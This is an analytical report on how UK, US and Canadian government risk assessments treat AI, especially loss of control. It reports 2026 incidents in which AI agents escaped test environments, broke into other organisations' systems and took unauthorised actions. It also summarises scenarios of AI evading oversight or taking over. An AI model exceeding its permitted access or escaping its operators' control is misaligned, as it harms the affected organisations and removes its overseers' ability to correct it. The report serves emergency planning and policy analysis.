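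For the short term, officials expected that AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who had lost work. They also thought easier access to AI, particularly through open-source models, could help less skilled attackers. For the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs would disappear or change, and whether an arms race between countries would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. They didn't say how many years either period covers.

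The diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of a few technology companies. The two acute ones are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The link with the largest possible death toll is labelled "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". Officials had put large attacks of this type in the top impact row of the 2020 grid, beside pandemics. The label doesn't show whether AI makes such an attack slightly more likely or many times more likely.

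In the AI entry, officials did not mention loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. The harms they described come from misuse, defects and economic change. The phrase about progress "outpacing safety measures" comes closest, but officials did not develop it or consider what would happen if progress sped up. Three months later, on 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, head of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, warned of autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*, dated 4 September 2026, MPs raised with the AI minister the case of OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. The CRA entry would not have prepared anyone for that event.

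### What a planner gets in place of a score

The two documents give planners quite different things to work with.

| What a planner might ask | Acute risk in the National Risk Register | AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | a percentage band | no estimate |
| Over what period? | two years for malicious risks, five for others | "short-term" and "longer-term", with no number of years |
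| How bad could it be? | a score from seven kinds of impact | examples of harm, mostly without amounts |
| What might happen? | a reasonable worst-case scenario | a few possible developments |
| How sure are officials? | uncertainty lines around the point | a short list of open questions |
| What should we do? | the capabilities needed to respond and recover | examples of existing programmes, and a workshop method |

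The workshop method comes closest to replacing the score. Officials suggest that an organisation gather a mixed group of its experts and pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random to avoid favourites. The group writes short scenarios in which those risks combine, keeps the most challenging one and traces its effects over one year, then two to three, three to five and five to twenty years. Finally, it looks for ways to reduce the harm, adapt to it or take advantage of it, identifies activities to continue or wind down, and settles on three priorities.

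In their worked example, officials imagined that AI-designed ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. In the scenario, companies try to hire more security staff, but skills are scarce, so many companies stay exposed. A retailer or a hospital would probably learn more from working through this than from seeing AI as a dot in the middle of a grid. The exercise makes people think about how one problem worsens another, which single scores show poorly.

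The workshop method is less suited to catastrophic risks. Officials warn that discussions tend to drift towards utopia or dystopia, and they suggest asking about the upside or downside to bring them back. They also tell groups to begin by rejecting nothing as too improbable. But a group that follows the advice about extremes could still dismiss a scenario in which AI does enormous damage, whereas the owner of a risk in the register has to write down the worst plausible case.

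The lack of numbers also keeps AI's chronic risk entry from affecting the national planning assumptions. Officials base each assumption on the largest figure that any risk produces, so an entry without figures for casualties, costs or duration can't raise any of them. AI can affect the assumptions only through acute risks, for instance if the owner of a cyber or biological scenario decides that AI has made the worst plausible attack worse.

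### The science department's AI risk register

Scenarios for loss of control exist inside government, in a third document. In a March 2023 white paper on regulating AI, the government proposed a register of AI risks across the economy that regulators could use in their own assessments, and planned a central team to monitor those risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took on the work.

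Some of the team's information may come from other departments. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, guidance for public bodies that use AI, encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with the science department's central AI risk team. The aim is to identify where funding work on the causes and treatment of risks would be most worthwhile. These logs mainly cover risks from the government's own use of AI, a much narrower subject than the register's.

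Jarvis gave the clearest public account of the register's scope in February 2026, when he said in an answer about loss of control that it covers national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say how many risks it lists, whether officials score them, or over what period. The government doesn't appear to have published the register, so outsiders can't check how detailed its scenarios are.

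If officials tried to plot loss of control on the national risk grid, they would probably struggle most with likelihood. The House of Lords Library wrote that both the likelihood of loss of control and the damage it would do are uncertain. A risk owner in the science department could still write a worst-case scenario and estimate its harm without a probability. Officials may already have done so.

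Ministers' other answers suggest that the science department had a broader view of AI than the one in the CRA. On 5 March 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister there, wrote that the government was preparing for emerging risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts". Asked the same day how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control, Narayan replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. Neither very rapid progress nor loss of control is in the CRA's AI entry, which the government had published eight months earlier.

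The department responsible may have changed since then. In their September letter, MPs addressed Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and a department for business, innovation, science and trade. The Cabinet Office runs the National Risk Register, so if the AI register moved with him, the people who keep the government's loss-of-control scenarios may now work more closely with the people who decide what goes on the grid.

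## Is advanced AI a chronic risk, an acute risk or both?

The government leaves AI off its likelihood and impact grid because it regards AI as a chronic risk. Its definition of chronic risk has become stricter and fits some AI dangers much better than others.

In the 2023 register, the UK government wrote that chronic risks develop over a longer timeframe "generally, but not always", and that acute risks "may require" an emergency response. Its guide to the 2026 edition describes acute risks as "time bound events that require a sudden emergency response", and chronic ones as doing their damage "over many years". The 2023 register also distinguishes the two by the kind of response they call for. Governments deal with chronic risks through changes in strategy and policy, and with acute risks through the emergency services and crisis management.

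"AI" is too broad a subject for that test, just as "weather" would be. It works better on one danger at a time.

### Sorting the dangers

Gradual job loss is the clearest chronic case. In the CRA, the UK government identified roles with repetitive tasks, such as those in finance and insurance, as especially exposed to automation. If AI replaced many of those workers over several years, ministers would respond with training, benefits and tax changes, and no single event would require an emergency response. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes or riots, but industrial action and public disorder already have entries on the grid.

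Trust in information mostly wears away slowly too, but a false story can do damage within hours if it spreads during a terrorist attack or a disaster. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) covers a report in which researchers urge the government to prepare for this. Under their proposals, officials would find and remove harmful content before it spread widely, and use chatbots to amplify accurate information. AI companies would show prominent warnings to people who ask a chatbot about an unfolding event. These are emergency measures, but something other than AI would usually have caused the emergency, so it seems reasonable to include the false stories in that emergency's scenario instead of giving them their own.

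An AI-assisted cyber attack is acute under either version of the definition, because a hospital whose computers stop working needs help the same day, whether or not AI wrote the malicious code. AI's contribution to the threat, however, is lasting. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that companies were soon using Chinese "open-weight" models with capabilities like those of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Open-weight models are easier to modify and turn into weapons because people can run them on their own computers, and developers can't recall a model that others have already copied. The chronic label therefore describes the spread of these capabilities quite well.

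The same is true of an AI-assisted biological attack. The 2023 grid divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into three sizes. Officials gave small and medium attacks a 5–25% likelihood, with limited and moderate impact respectively, and rated the impact of larger ones as catastrophic. Each size combines all four kinds of weapon, but in the CRA officials link AI to biology. Suppose an attack of a given size has a 10% chance of happening, and biological weapons account for two of those percentage points. If AI doubled the biological part, the total would rise to about 12%, and the score would not change.

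The failure of a widely used AI system is also an acute risk, even without an attacker. If a model that thousands of organisations relied on went offline, the emergency would resemble the "digital resilience failure" that the government added in 2026. The resemblance is weaker if the model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers, because organisations might take weeks to notice and the emergency would have no obvious beginning.

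The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, argued early on that the register should cover dangers like these. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), CLTR wrote that AI was missing from the acute risks even though officials recognised that it spans the chronic and acute categories. It gave the examples that AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. Of these, AI-related accidents probably have the least coverage in the 2026 edition.

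### Where loss of control belongs

Loss of control is harder to classify as chronic or acute, partly because people use the phrase for events of very different severity. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, proposed three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes catastrophic incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". This may be the most useful distinction for emergency planning. If control can be regained, responders can still work to restore it, and the event fits the acute definition well. If it cannot, an emergency response comes too late. Gruetzemacher argues that this possibility demands immediate investment in resilience, to restrict the weak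 points that an AI system could attack. That is long-term policy work, which is how the government handles chronic risks, even though the event itself might take only days. The UK definitions therefore do not fit this case well, because they link the timing of a danger to the kind of response it needs.

Other researchers treat loss of control as an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) covers loss of control alongside the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and counts as catastrophic only events that cause at least billions of dollars in damage. Damage in the billions scores 4 out of 5 for economic cost on the UK's impact scale, so an event that met this definition would score highly on economic cost alone.

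Responders would also need to know when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Flood planners can use river levels and epidemiologists can use case counts. Without a comparable measure for AI, officials could agree that an incident was acute and still disagree about whether it had started.

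### How far the comparison with floods goes

For other dangers, officials already separate chronic risks from related acute ones. Climate change is chronic, while the floods and wildfires it worsens are acute. Antimicrobial resistance is chronic and a pandemic is acute, but officials warned in the 2023 register that more people could die of secondary bacterial infections in a pandemic if antibiotics no longer worked.

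AI as a general development resembles the chronic half of each pair because it is continuous and affects many parts of society, and no emergency service could respond to all of it at once. Calling a risk chronic doesn't imply that it is small. Officials estimated in 2023 that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, more than seven times the threshold for the top band for deaths.

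Some people in industry think the chronic label is useful. In *Chronic risk in a digital age* (2025), BAE Systems, a defence company that also sells cyber security services, called AI a chronic risk "already embedded in today's threat landscape" and argued that organisations can no longer rely only on short-term threat models. A company that treated AI only as a possible future emergency might well neglect the weaknesses AI was already creating in its systems.

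The split works for climate change because its acute risks have their own entries. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise the figure to 8 million by 2050. The owner of a flood risk can use such projections to revise the scenario and its scores. The table shows how far AI follows the same pattern.

| Chronic risk | Emergency it could worsen or cause | Acute entry in the 2026 register |
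|---|---|---|
| Climate change | flooding | coastal, river and surface-water flooding |
| Antimicrobial resistance | pandemic | pandemic |
| AI | cyber attack | several, including attacks on water and data infrastructure |
| AI | biological attack | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks |
| AI | outage of a widely used system | digital resilience failure |
| AI | loss of control | none |

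Floods happened before people warmed the climate, and criminals would attack computer systems without AI. In both cases, a chronic risk makes an existing emergency worse. But loss of control can't happen without AI, so the list has no older emergency whose owner could add AI to the assessment.

Defenders of the current arrangement could argue that loss of control would reach the public as a cyber attack, a power cut or an IT outage, which are all in the register, and that the register only has to be representative. This is a good argument about the consequences, since a hospital without electricity needs generators whatever the cause. But responders would also have to stop the AI system, which might mean finding out where copies of it were running, getting a company to shut it down or cutting off its computing power. None of those measures would help much against a storm or a faulty software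 update.

The government plots variants of a risk separately when they need different plans, as it does for flooding. That practice seems to favour a separate scenario here, because stopping an AI system that its operators can't control differs from stopping a ransomware gang at least as much as river flooding differs from surface-water flooding.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction between sudden and gradual ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, for example when a system far more capable than people pursues a goal and eliminates anyone who might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a "triggering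 event" causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses systems analysis to explain how small harms could add up. A disturbance starts in one place and spreads through connections, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. The effects then reinforce each other until the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly. In her illustration, set in 2040, the danger comes from the way several problems interact. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

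The decisive hypothesis describes an acute risk. The accumulative hypothesis resembles a chronic risk, and Kasirzadeh compares it with the build-up of greenhouse gases, but it ends in an event. The trigger for that event may be modest, such as a cyber attack or a bank failure that a more resilient society would have withstood.

A system that scores events one at a time can miss how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The impact of an event depends on the state of the country when it happens, so a cyber attack that deserves a moderate score today could deserve a catastrophic one after ten years of declining resilience. The score would rise only if the risk owner reassessed the country's resilience as well as the attack. An unscored assessment of chronic risks wouldn't show the change either.

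Kasirzadeh describes a possible causal path without estimating its probability, and she leaves the location of the critical thresholds to other work. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes the accumulative kind. An official could fairly dismiss the 2040 scenario as too unlikely for a reasonable worst case. But the mechanism doesn't require civilisation to collapse. If a country's hospitals came to rely on AI and lost the staff who could work without it, an ordinary outage would do more harm.

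Loss of control could also have a long build-up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its *Q&A*, expects it to happen "gradually, and then suddenly" rather than overnight with obvious warnings. Apollo Research describes long-term changes that could bring society into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control. If both are right, officials have the best chance of preventing the emergency while the risk still looks chronic, but they also need an emergency plan in case prevention fails.

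### Two incidents from 2026

The definitions can be applied to real incidents from summer 2026. Small Wars Journal reports that on 22 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then examined its recent cyber security tests and found three instances in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents it was testing had also taken unauthorised actions.

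Both incidents were acute, since each was a discrete event and the people responsible had to act quickly once they knew about it. But they were far too small for the register. The UK government requires a substantial impact on the country's safety, security or critical systems "at a national level" for a risk to be included, and the scores mainly count harm inside the UK. Hugging Face is an American company, and the break-in is not known to have killed anyone or interrupted an essential service in Britain. The operator in the AI Security Institute's case was part of the British government, but that incident isn't known to have disrupted any national service either.

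They were not catastrophic losses of control by Gruetzemacher's standard either, because the operators apparently regained control without extreme cost. They are better described as near misses.

However, officials score scenarios, often built from events that did the UK little or no harm. For the 2026 edition, they used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to reassess the risk of a national power outage. They also added a scenario for a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on the sector. By the same reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that a more serious one is plausible, even though it wouldn't qualify for an entry itself.

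The best reason to discount that evidence is that Narayan assured MPs existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. An official could conclude that a national emergency of this kind is one of the highly unlikely variations that a reasonable worst case should leave out. That conclusion is harder to defend because the affected organisations had already met their own countries' cyber security standards.

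If officials wrote a scenario for loss of control, they would have to decide whether to class it as malicious. The July break-in showed capability and a vulnerable target, but officials also consider intent when they assess hostile acts, and no person is known to have intended this one. If they classed loss of control as an accident, they would usually use historical records, and the public record of AI agents breaking into other organisations is very short. The choice also determines whether they assess the risk over two years or five.

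Anthropic found the three intrusions only when it looked back after OpenAI's disclosure. This kind of delay is a problem for any emergency planning. A flood is obvious to everyone, but an AI system could cause a discrete event that needs an urgent response before anyone knows it has happened.

### What risk owners have to show

The main answer to this criticism is a rule in the UK government's 2026 guide that risk owners "must also evidence" how chronic risks make acute events worse. This divides the work sensibly. Officials who assess water supplies, for example, know how a treatment plant fails and are probably better placed than AI specialists to judge what an attacker with better tools could do to one.

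The word "must" is also stronger than what ministers said a few months earlier. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the UK was protected against extreme weather, a cyber attack and supply chain disruption happening at once. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, answered for the government that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks during every update. The government may have tightened the rule since then, or it may have had two different expectations all along, since linked risks and chronic risks are not quite the same thing.

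The register has 95 risks and the CRA has 26, so there are 2,470 possible pairs. Many are irrelevant, such as AI and volcanic eruptions, but a risk owner with limited time will probably write only a few lines on most of the rest.

The UK Government also paused a project on how long-term trends interact with some of the acute risks in the NSRA. It announced the pause on the project's page, *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050*, adding that the work was entering a new phase and that the process for assessing chronic risks was still being established. The pause therefore probably dates from before the CRA came out in July 2025, and the CRA may have taken over some of the work.

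The public can't check the result, because the published scores don't separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects a risk. The duty to provide evidence falls on the owners of acute risks, and loss of control is not one of those risks, so no owner has to provide evidence about it.

### What an entry would add

An entry in the register has a scenario, an owner, and a list of the capabilities needed for response and recovery. Outside experts have challenged the assessment, and local planners can use it in their own registers.

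Ownership matters most when several departments have to act together. The UK government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry describes how this would work in a national power outage. The energy department would lead, working with the National Energy System Operator to restore power quickly. Other departments would deal with the effects on services such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. For some catastrophic risks, the Cabinet Office and the lead department also run a joint board that reviews plans for individual sectors and can escalate problems to ministers.

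The government has not publicly described such an arrangement for loss of control. In his March answer about coordinating preparations, Narayan named no lead department or response plan, though he mentioned a programme that will distribute up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with their operators' goals. The government later funded a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, so it can prepare without a register entry. With an entry, that team would have an agreed scenario to rehearse, and other organisations would know what to expect.

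The list of response capabilities might be the most valuable part, because writing it would force officials to ask what they could actually do. The think tank CLTR concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon. It called the existing safeguards, which depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies, "imperfect and fragile". It wanted Parliament to let ministers demand information from AI companies in an emergency, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. It also wanted a legal duty on companies to report serious incidents. Officials listing the capabilities needed to stop a runaway AI system would find the same gaps.

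Local planners would gain less. A fire service or council can't shut down an AI model. It would have to deal with the loss of power, water or communications, and it already has scenarios for those.

An entry in the register also doesn't guarantee action on the risk. CLTR noted in 2023 that officials had dropped the short sections on "what's being done about the risk" that appeared in the 2020 register. It asked them to name the department or team responsible for each risk and to set deadlines for action.

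Severe space weather, which can damage satellites and electricity networks, shows how weak planning for a listed risk can be. Officials rated its impact as significant in 2023. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) reported that the centre of government still had "an incomplete understanding" of how sectors planned to respond, and that exercises to test the plans had been limited. The auditors saw the science department's new responsibility for coordinating the risk as an opportunity for improvement, so they evidently thought ownership mattered, even if it hadn't been enough.

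CLTR's wider proposal would work whether AI is listed as a chronic risk, an acute risk or both. CLTR modelled its plan for AI emergencies on the UK's approach to biological security and called for a similar national strategy for AI security. The government lists antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and pandemics and deliberate biological attacks as acute risks, and has a single strategy for biological threats. It could treat AI the same way by keeping the chronic entry and adding an acute one for loss of control.

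## How do other governments' risk assessments treat AI?

The UK government can leave AI off its grid without publishing any view of how likely an AI emergency is. American researchers had less freedom to omit likelihoods, because Congress had asked for them. A Canadian government agency had about 500 people rate AI on five-point scales for likelihood and impact, and published the ranking.

### What Congress asked for

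In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to send Congress a report on such risks and requires a new report every ten years.

Congress did not name AI among its examples, which were severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The researchers who did the assessment took the last of these to mean AI and synthetic biology, and they covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

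The Act requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It also requires estimates for the most worrying individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The total has no such exception, which is odd, because an assessor could lawfully decline to give AI a likelihood but would then have trouble producing a credible total.

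Thirty years is a much longer period than the UK register covers. A danger with a steady 1% chance every year has about a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 26% chance within thirty. On the UK's likelihood bands, that would raise its score from 3 to 5. The length of the period matters even more for a danger that grows as technology improves.

The ten-year cycle works poorly for AI, because an account of AI from 2024 is unlikely to still be accurate in 2033, when the next report is due. The cycle makes sense for supervolcanoes, since the odds of an eruption will be about the same then.

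### What the researchers gave each hazard

The first report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned it from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. It is based on a review of unclassified research, with no new survey of experts. For each threat, it covers how a catastrophe could happen, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade and what people could do about it. The findings do not necessarily represent the department's view.

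The US assessment covers four categories of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Its lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer". The UK's entire scale for deaths, where the top score starts at just over 1,000, fits inside that band. An event can therefore be rated catastrophic in the UK and still be far smaller than the catastrophes Congress had in mind.

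The table shows what Willis and colleagues wrote about likelihood in their summary. The last column converts their figures to the 30 years Congress specified, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Threat | Likelihood in the RAND summary | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, which could devastate a city | about once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, which could devastate a country | about once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
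| Asteroid about 3,000 metres wide, which could cause global devastation | about once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano | about once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | no single figure |
| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | no figure |
| Pandemic | no figure, though human behaviour makes one more likely | no figure |
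| AI | "deeply uncertain" | no figure |

AI was one of the threats without a number. Willis and colleagues concluded that scientists understood only asteroids and supervolcanoes well enough to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe. They wrote that for the other four threats, including AI, uncertainty that nobody can remove prevents a reliable assessment.

The UK government, by contrast, puts the chance of a severe pandemic at 5–25% over five years. The two positions are compatible because the UK scenario is a national emergency of a kind that has happened before, while the American researchers were asking about a pandemic that would set back civilisation. An AI emergency on the UK scale might likewise be easier to score than an AI catastrophe that would set back civilisation, since it would need to kill far fewer people and could resemble past incidents.

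### Why AI got no likelihood

Willis and colleagues expected some readers to look for probabilities and explained why they had mostly avoided them. The simplest reason was a lack of evidence, since AI has never caused a global catastrophe and there was little rigorous modelling of how it might. Structured methods for collecting expert judgements can sometimes make up for missing evidence, but the researchers thought they would probably fall short for a risk so new.

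Another reason is their view that AI, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, has no physical effect of its own and mainly makes other dangers worse. Nobody has a credible probability for nuclear war, so nobody can have one for a nuclear war that AI helps to start. This argument is strong for nuclear war but weaker for a cyber attack on a power grid, which governments already score.

They also doubted that one probability scale could usefully compare processes as different as volcanic eruptions and software development, and wrote that it would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

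"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model of the future to use, what probabilities to use in it or how to value the possible outcomes. For AI, much of the difficulty is that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make about safety, regulation and use.

Willis and colleagues reported some existing estimates in the AI chapter. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median was also 5% for the same question in 2016, and 2% for a similar question in 2019. In another study, 80 participants, including 32 with AI expertise, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

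The survey questions about the "long run" have no end date, so they can't be used to get a 30-year figure. If the risk in the estimate for 2050 were spread evenly over the 26 years from 2024, it would be about 1% in any five-year period, on the border between scores 2 and 3 in the UK register. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly when the technology is changing this fast, and a different pattern could easily move the score up or down a band.

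Leaving the AI figure out of the summary was defensible, because a bare 5% beside a supervolcano's 0.2% would look equally reliable, even though geologists derive the supervolcano figure from 47 known eruptions and the AI figure records a group's opinions. Treating AI differently from nuclear war is harder to defend. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues put the whole range of published estimates in the summary, which warns readers that the estimates disagree. They could have done the same for AI, since Congress had asked for expert estimates.

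Readers could also find the missing number reassuring when it shouldn't be. The researchers wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years, and called such ideas "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". Elsewhere they explained that low confidence in an outcome is not the same as a low probability of it. An official who read only the passage about takeover might conclude that the chance was close to zero, although the researchers describe the likelihood of AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain in the same chapter.

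### What the AI chapter offers instead

The chapter gives no likelihood. Willis and colleagues instead describe two broad ways things could go wrong. A malicious person could use AI to pursue a catastrophe, or AI could influence an important system in ways that conflict with human goals.

Their nuclear example shows how the second route could work. A military uses AI to help interpret warning data, and the system wrongly reports that enemy missiles are on the way, perhaps because of a design flaw or tampering by an attacker. A leader who trusts the system then orders retaliation. The researchers thought this much more likely than an AI system launching a weapon itself. Planners can work on each step of a scenario like this, including how they test the system, who checks the warning and how long the leader has to decide.

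They treated biological weapons in a similar way. In 2022 researchers set an AI drug-discovery tool to look for toxic molecules, and it generated candidates for chemical weapons. But somebody would still need equipment and skill to make the molecules, so controlling laboratory supplies can still work even if the information spreads.

The chapter is less helpful on trends. In the main text, Willis and colleagues wrote that uncertainties about AI made it difficult to judge with any confidence how the risk would change over the next decade. Yet they marked it as "Increasing" in a summary table, the same label they gave nuclear war. They may have meant that the direction was clear but the size was not, and one passage supports that reading. Someone who saw only the table would still get a firmer answer than the text gives.

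The largest gap is in how to handle an emergency. For each threat, the researchers listed ways to prevent it, interrupt it, reduce its effects and recover afterwards. For AI, they left the row on reducing effects empty and wrote that response and recovery were "not applicable" because a catastrophe could unfold in too many undefined ways. They did list measures of this kind for supervolcanoes, which nobody can prevent.

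That judgement looks too strong. UK planners already prepare for the consequences that many risks share. Congress had taken a similar approach in the same Act, which tells federal agencies to plan for civilians' basic needs after any catastrophic incident. RAND itself published a report on emergency preparedness for loss of control the next year. After the AI incidents of summer 2026, responders also had at least a few real cases to learn from.

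### The American register that has yet to appear

The United States may also get a register closer to the British kind. On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14239* (2025) to move more responsibility for emergencies to states, local governments and individuals. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* (2025), the president's national security adviser had 240 days to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register. That put the deadline at 13 November 2025.

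The register was still unfinished seven months after the deadline. When the White House (2026) released a new resilience strategy in June 2026, officials said they would implement the register. They do not appear to have published it since, so there is no American score for AI to compare with any British one.

The plans do show how such a register might treat AI. PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules, summarises the register's purpose as identifying and quantifying risks to infrastructure to inform intelligence agencies, private and state investment, and the federal budget. British officials have asked planners not to dwell on a risk's exact position on the grid, but the numbers would matter much more in a register that guides spending. For example, a project that halved a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss would save an average of $50 million a year, which a budget official could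 compare with the project's cost. The official could not do this calculation for an AI risk without a likelihood, so that risk might lose funding to smaller ones that are better measured.

The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) also says the government must quantify risk from realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An AI-assisted cyber attack on a water company would probably pass that test, since attacks on water companies already happen, but loss of control of an AI system could fail it. An official who wanted to exclude loss of control could quote the RAND passage about thought exercises, while one who wanted to include it could now point to real incidents in which agents exceeded their limits.

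This instruction is hard to reconcile with the 2022 Act, which requires a list of threats that includes "even those that may have very low likelihood". The UK takes a middle position by scoring a reasonable worst case. The White House might end up with a similar rule, but the word "speculative" makes it easier to exclude a danger because it is new.

### Canada's ratings

Policy Horizons Canada is the Canadian government's foresight centre, which explores how the future might develop. Its report *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) describes 35 events and circumstances that could disrupt Canadian society, from unaffordable housing to a world war. Staff drew up the list from published research, interviews, workshops and conversations with policy makers.

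Policy Horizons then surveyed around 500 people, a mix of colleagues, stakeholders and foresight experts inside and outside the government. Respondents rated each of the 35 disruptions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and chose how many years away it might be, from one to more than ten. Policy Horizons averaged the answers and plotted the disruptions on a chart that looks much like the British grid.

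One of the 35 disruptions was "Artificial intelligence runs wild". It came sixth when Policy Horizons combined likelihood and impact, and tenth on likelihood alone, but did not make the top ten for impact. On average, respondents expected it in six years, or around 2030.

AI ranked sixth overall because few disruptions scored near the top for both likelihood and impact. Only four were in the top ten for both, and they took the first four places: people being unable to tell what is true, ecosystem collapse, overwhelmed emergency services and cyber attacks that disable critical infrastructure. World war had the highest impact but missed the combined top ten. Policy Horizons did not explain how it combined the two ratings, and a different formula might change AI's place.

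The title suggests an AI that has escaped human control, but the description is much milder. It describes AI developing rapidly and its use becoming pervasive, while society cannot keep up and it is not widely understood where and how AI is being used. The examples include breaches of privacy, bias, floods of generated content, and heavy use of energy and water. The most alarming example is that AI might exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some respondents may have rated the title and others the description, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

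British officials would call this a chronic risk, since it has no starting date. The Canadian exercise shows that a government agency can put a chronic AI risk on a chart, but the result is hard to use. A reader in 2026 could argue that AI had already become pervasive and poorly understood, and the description gives no way to tell whether the disruption had happened.

The Canadian scales ran from 1 for low to 5 for high, and unlike the UK's scores, the numbers didn't stand for percentages or amounts of harm. All 35 disruptions averaged above 2 on both scales, even civil war in the United States, so respondents probably used the numbers to compare disruptions rather than to estimate probabilities. A planner can infer from the ranking that respondents worried more about AI than about most of the other disruptions, but not how likely the AI disruption is.

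Averages also hide disagreement. The chart would show an impact score of 3.5 for AI if half the respondents chose 5 and half chose 2, or if half chose 3 and half chose 4. The six-year estimate could likewise be an average of answers from people who expected the disruption within two years and people who expected it after ten.

The same respondents rated everything from Arctic trade to antibiotics, which makes the ranking more consistent than one in which each department scores its own subject, as under the UK's system of risk owners. But few of the respondents can have known much about AI.

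Policy Horizons' analysts picked out eight disruptions that they thought survey respondents had underestimated, including world war and the failure of antibiotics, and warned that people sometimes rate a severe event as improbable because it is hard to imagine. AI was not among the eight, but it was already in the top ten, so the omission may mean only that the analysts thought it had received enough attention.

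### Linked disruptions

The survey also covered connections between disruptions, which the UK grid leaves out. For each of seven disruptions that Policy Horizons had chosen, respondents picked two others that it would make more likely. AI running wild was closely connected with cyber attacks, confusion about what is true, failing democracies, overwhelmed emergency services and billionaires with too much power. Policy Horizons warned that these six could reinforce each other and create "a perfect storm".

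It also claimed that the connections make each of the six more likely than its score suggests. That doesn't follow if respondents had already accounted for the connections in their scores. Suppose two disruptions each have a 20% chance. If they are independent, both happen 4% of the time, and if one always brings the other, both happen 20% of the time. Each disruption still has a 20% chance in both cases. Connections raise the chance of facing several disruptions at once, which is a problem for an emergency service that has to deal with all of them.

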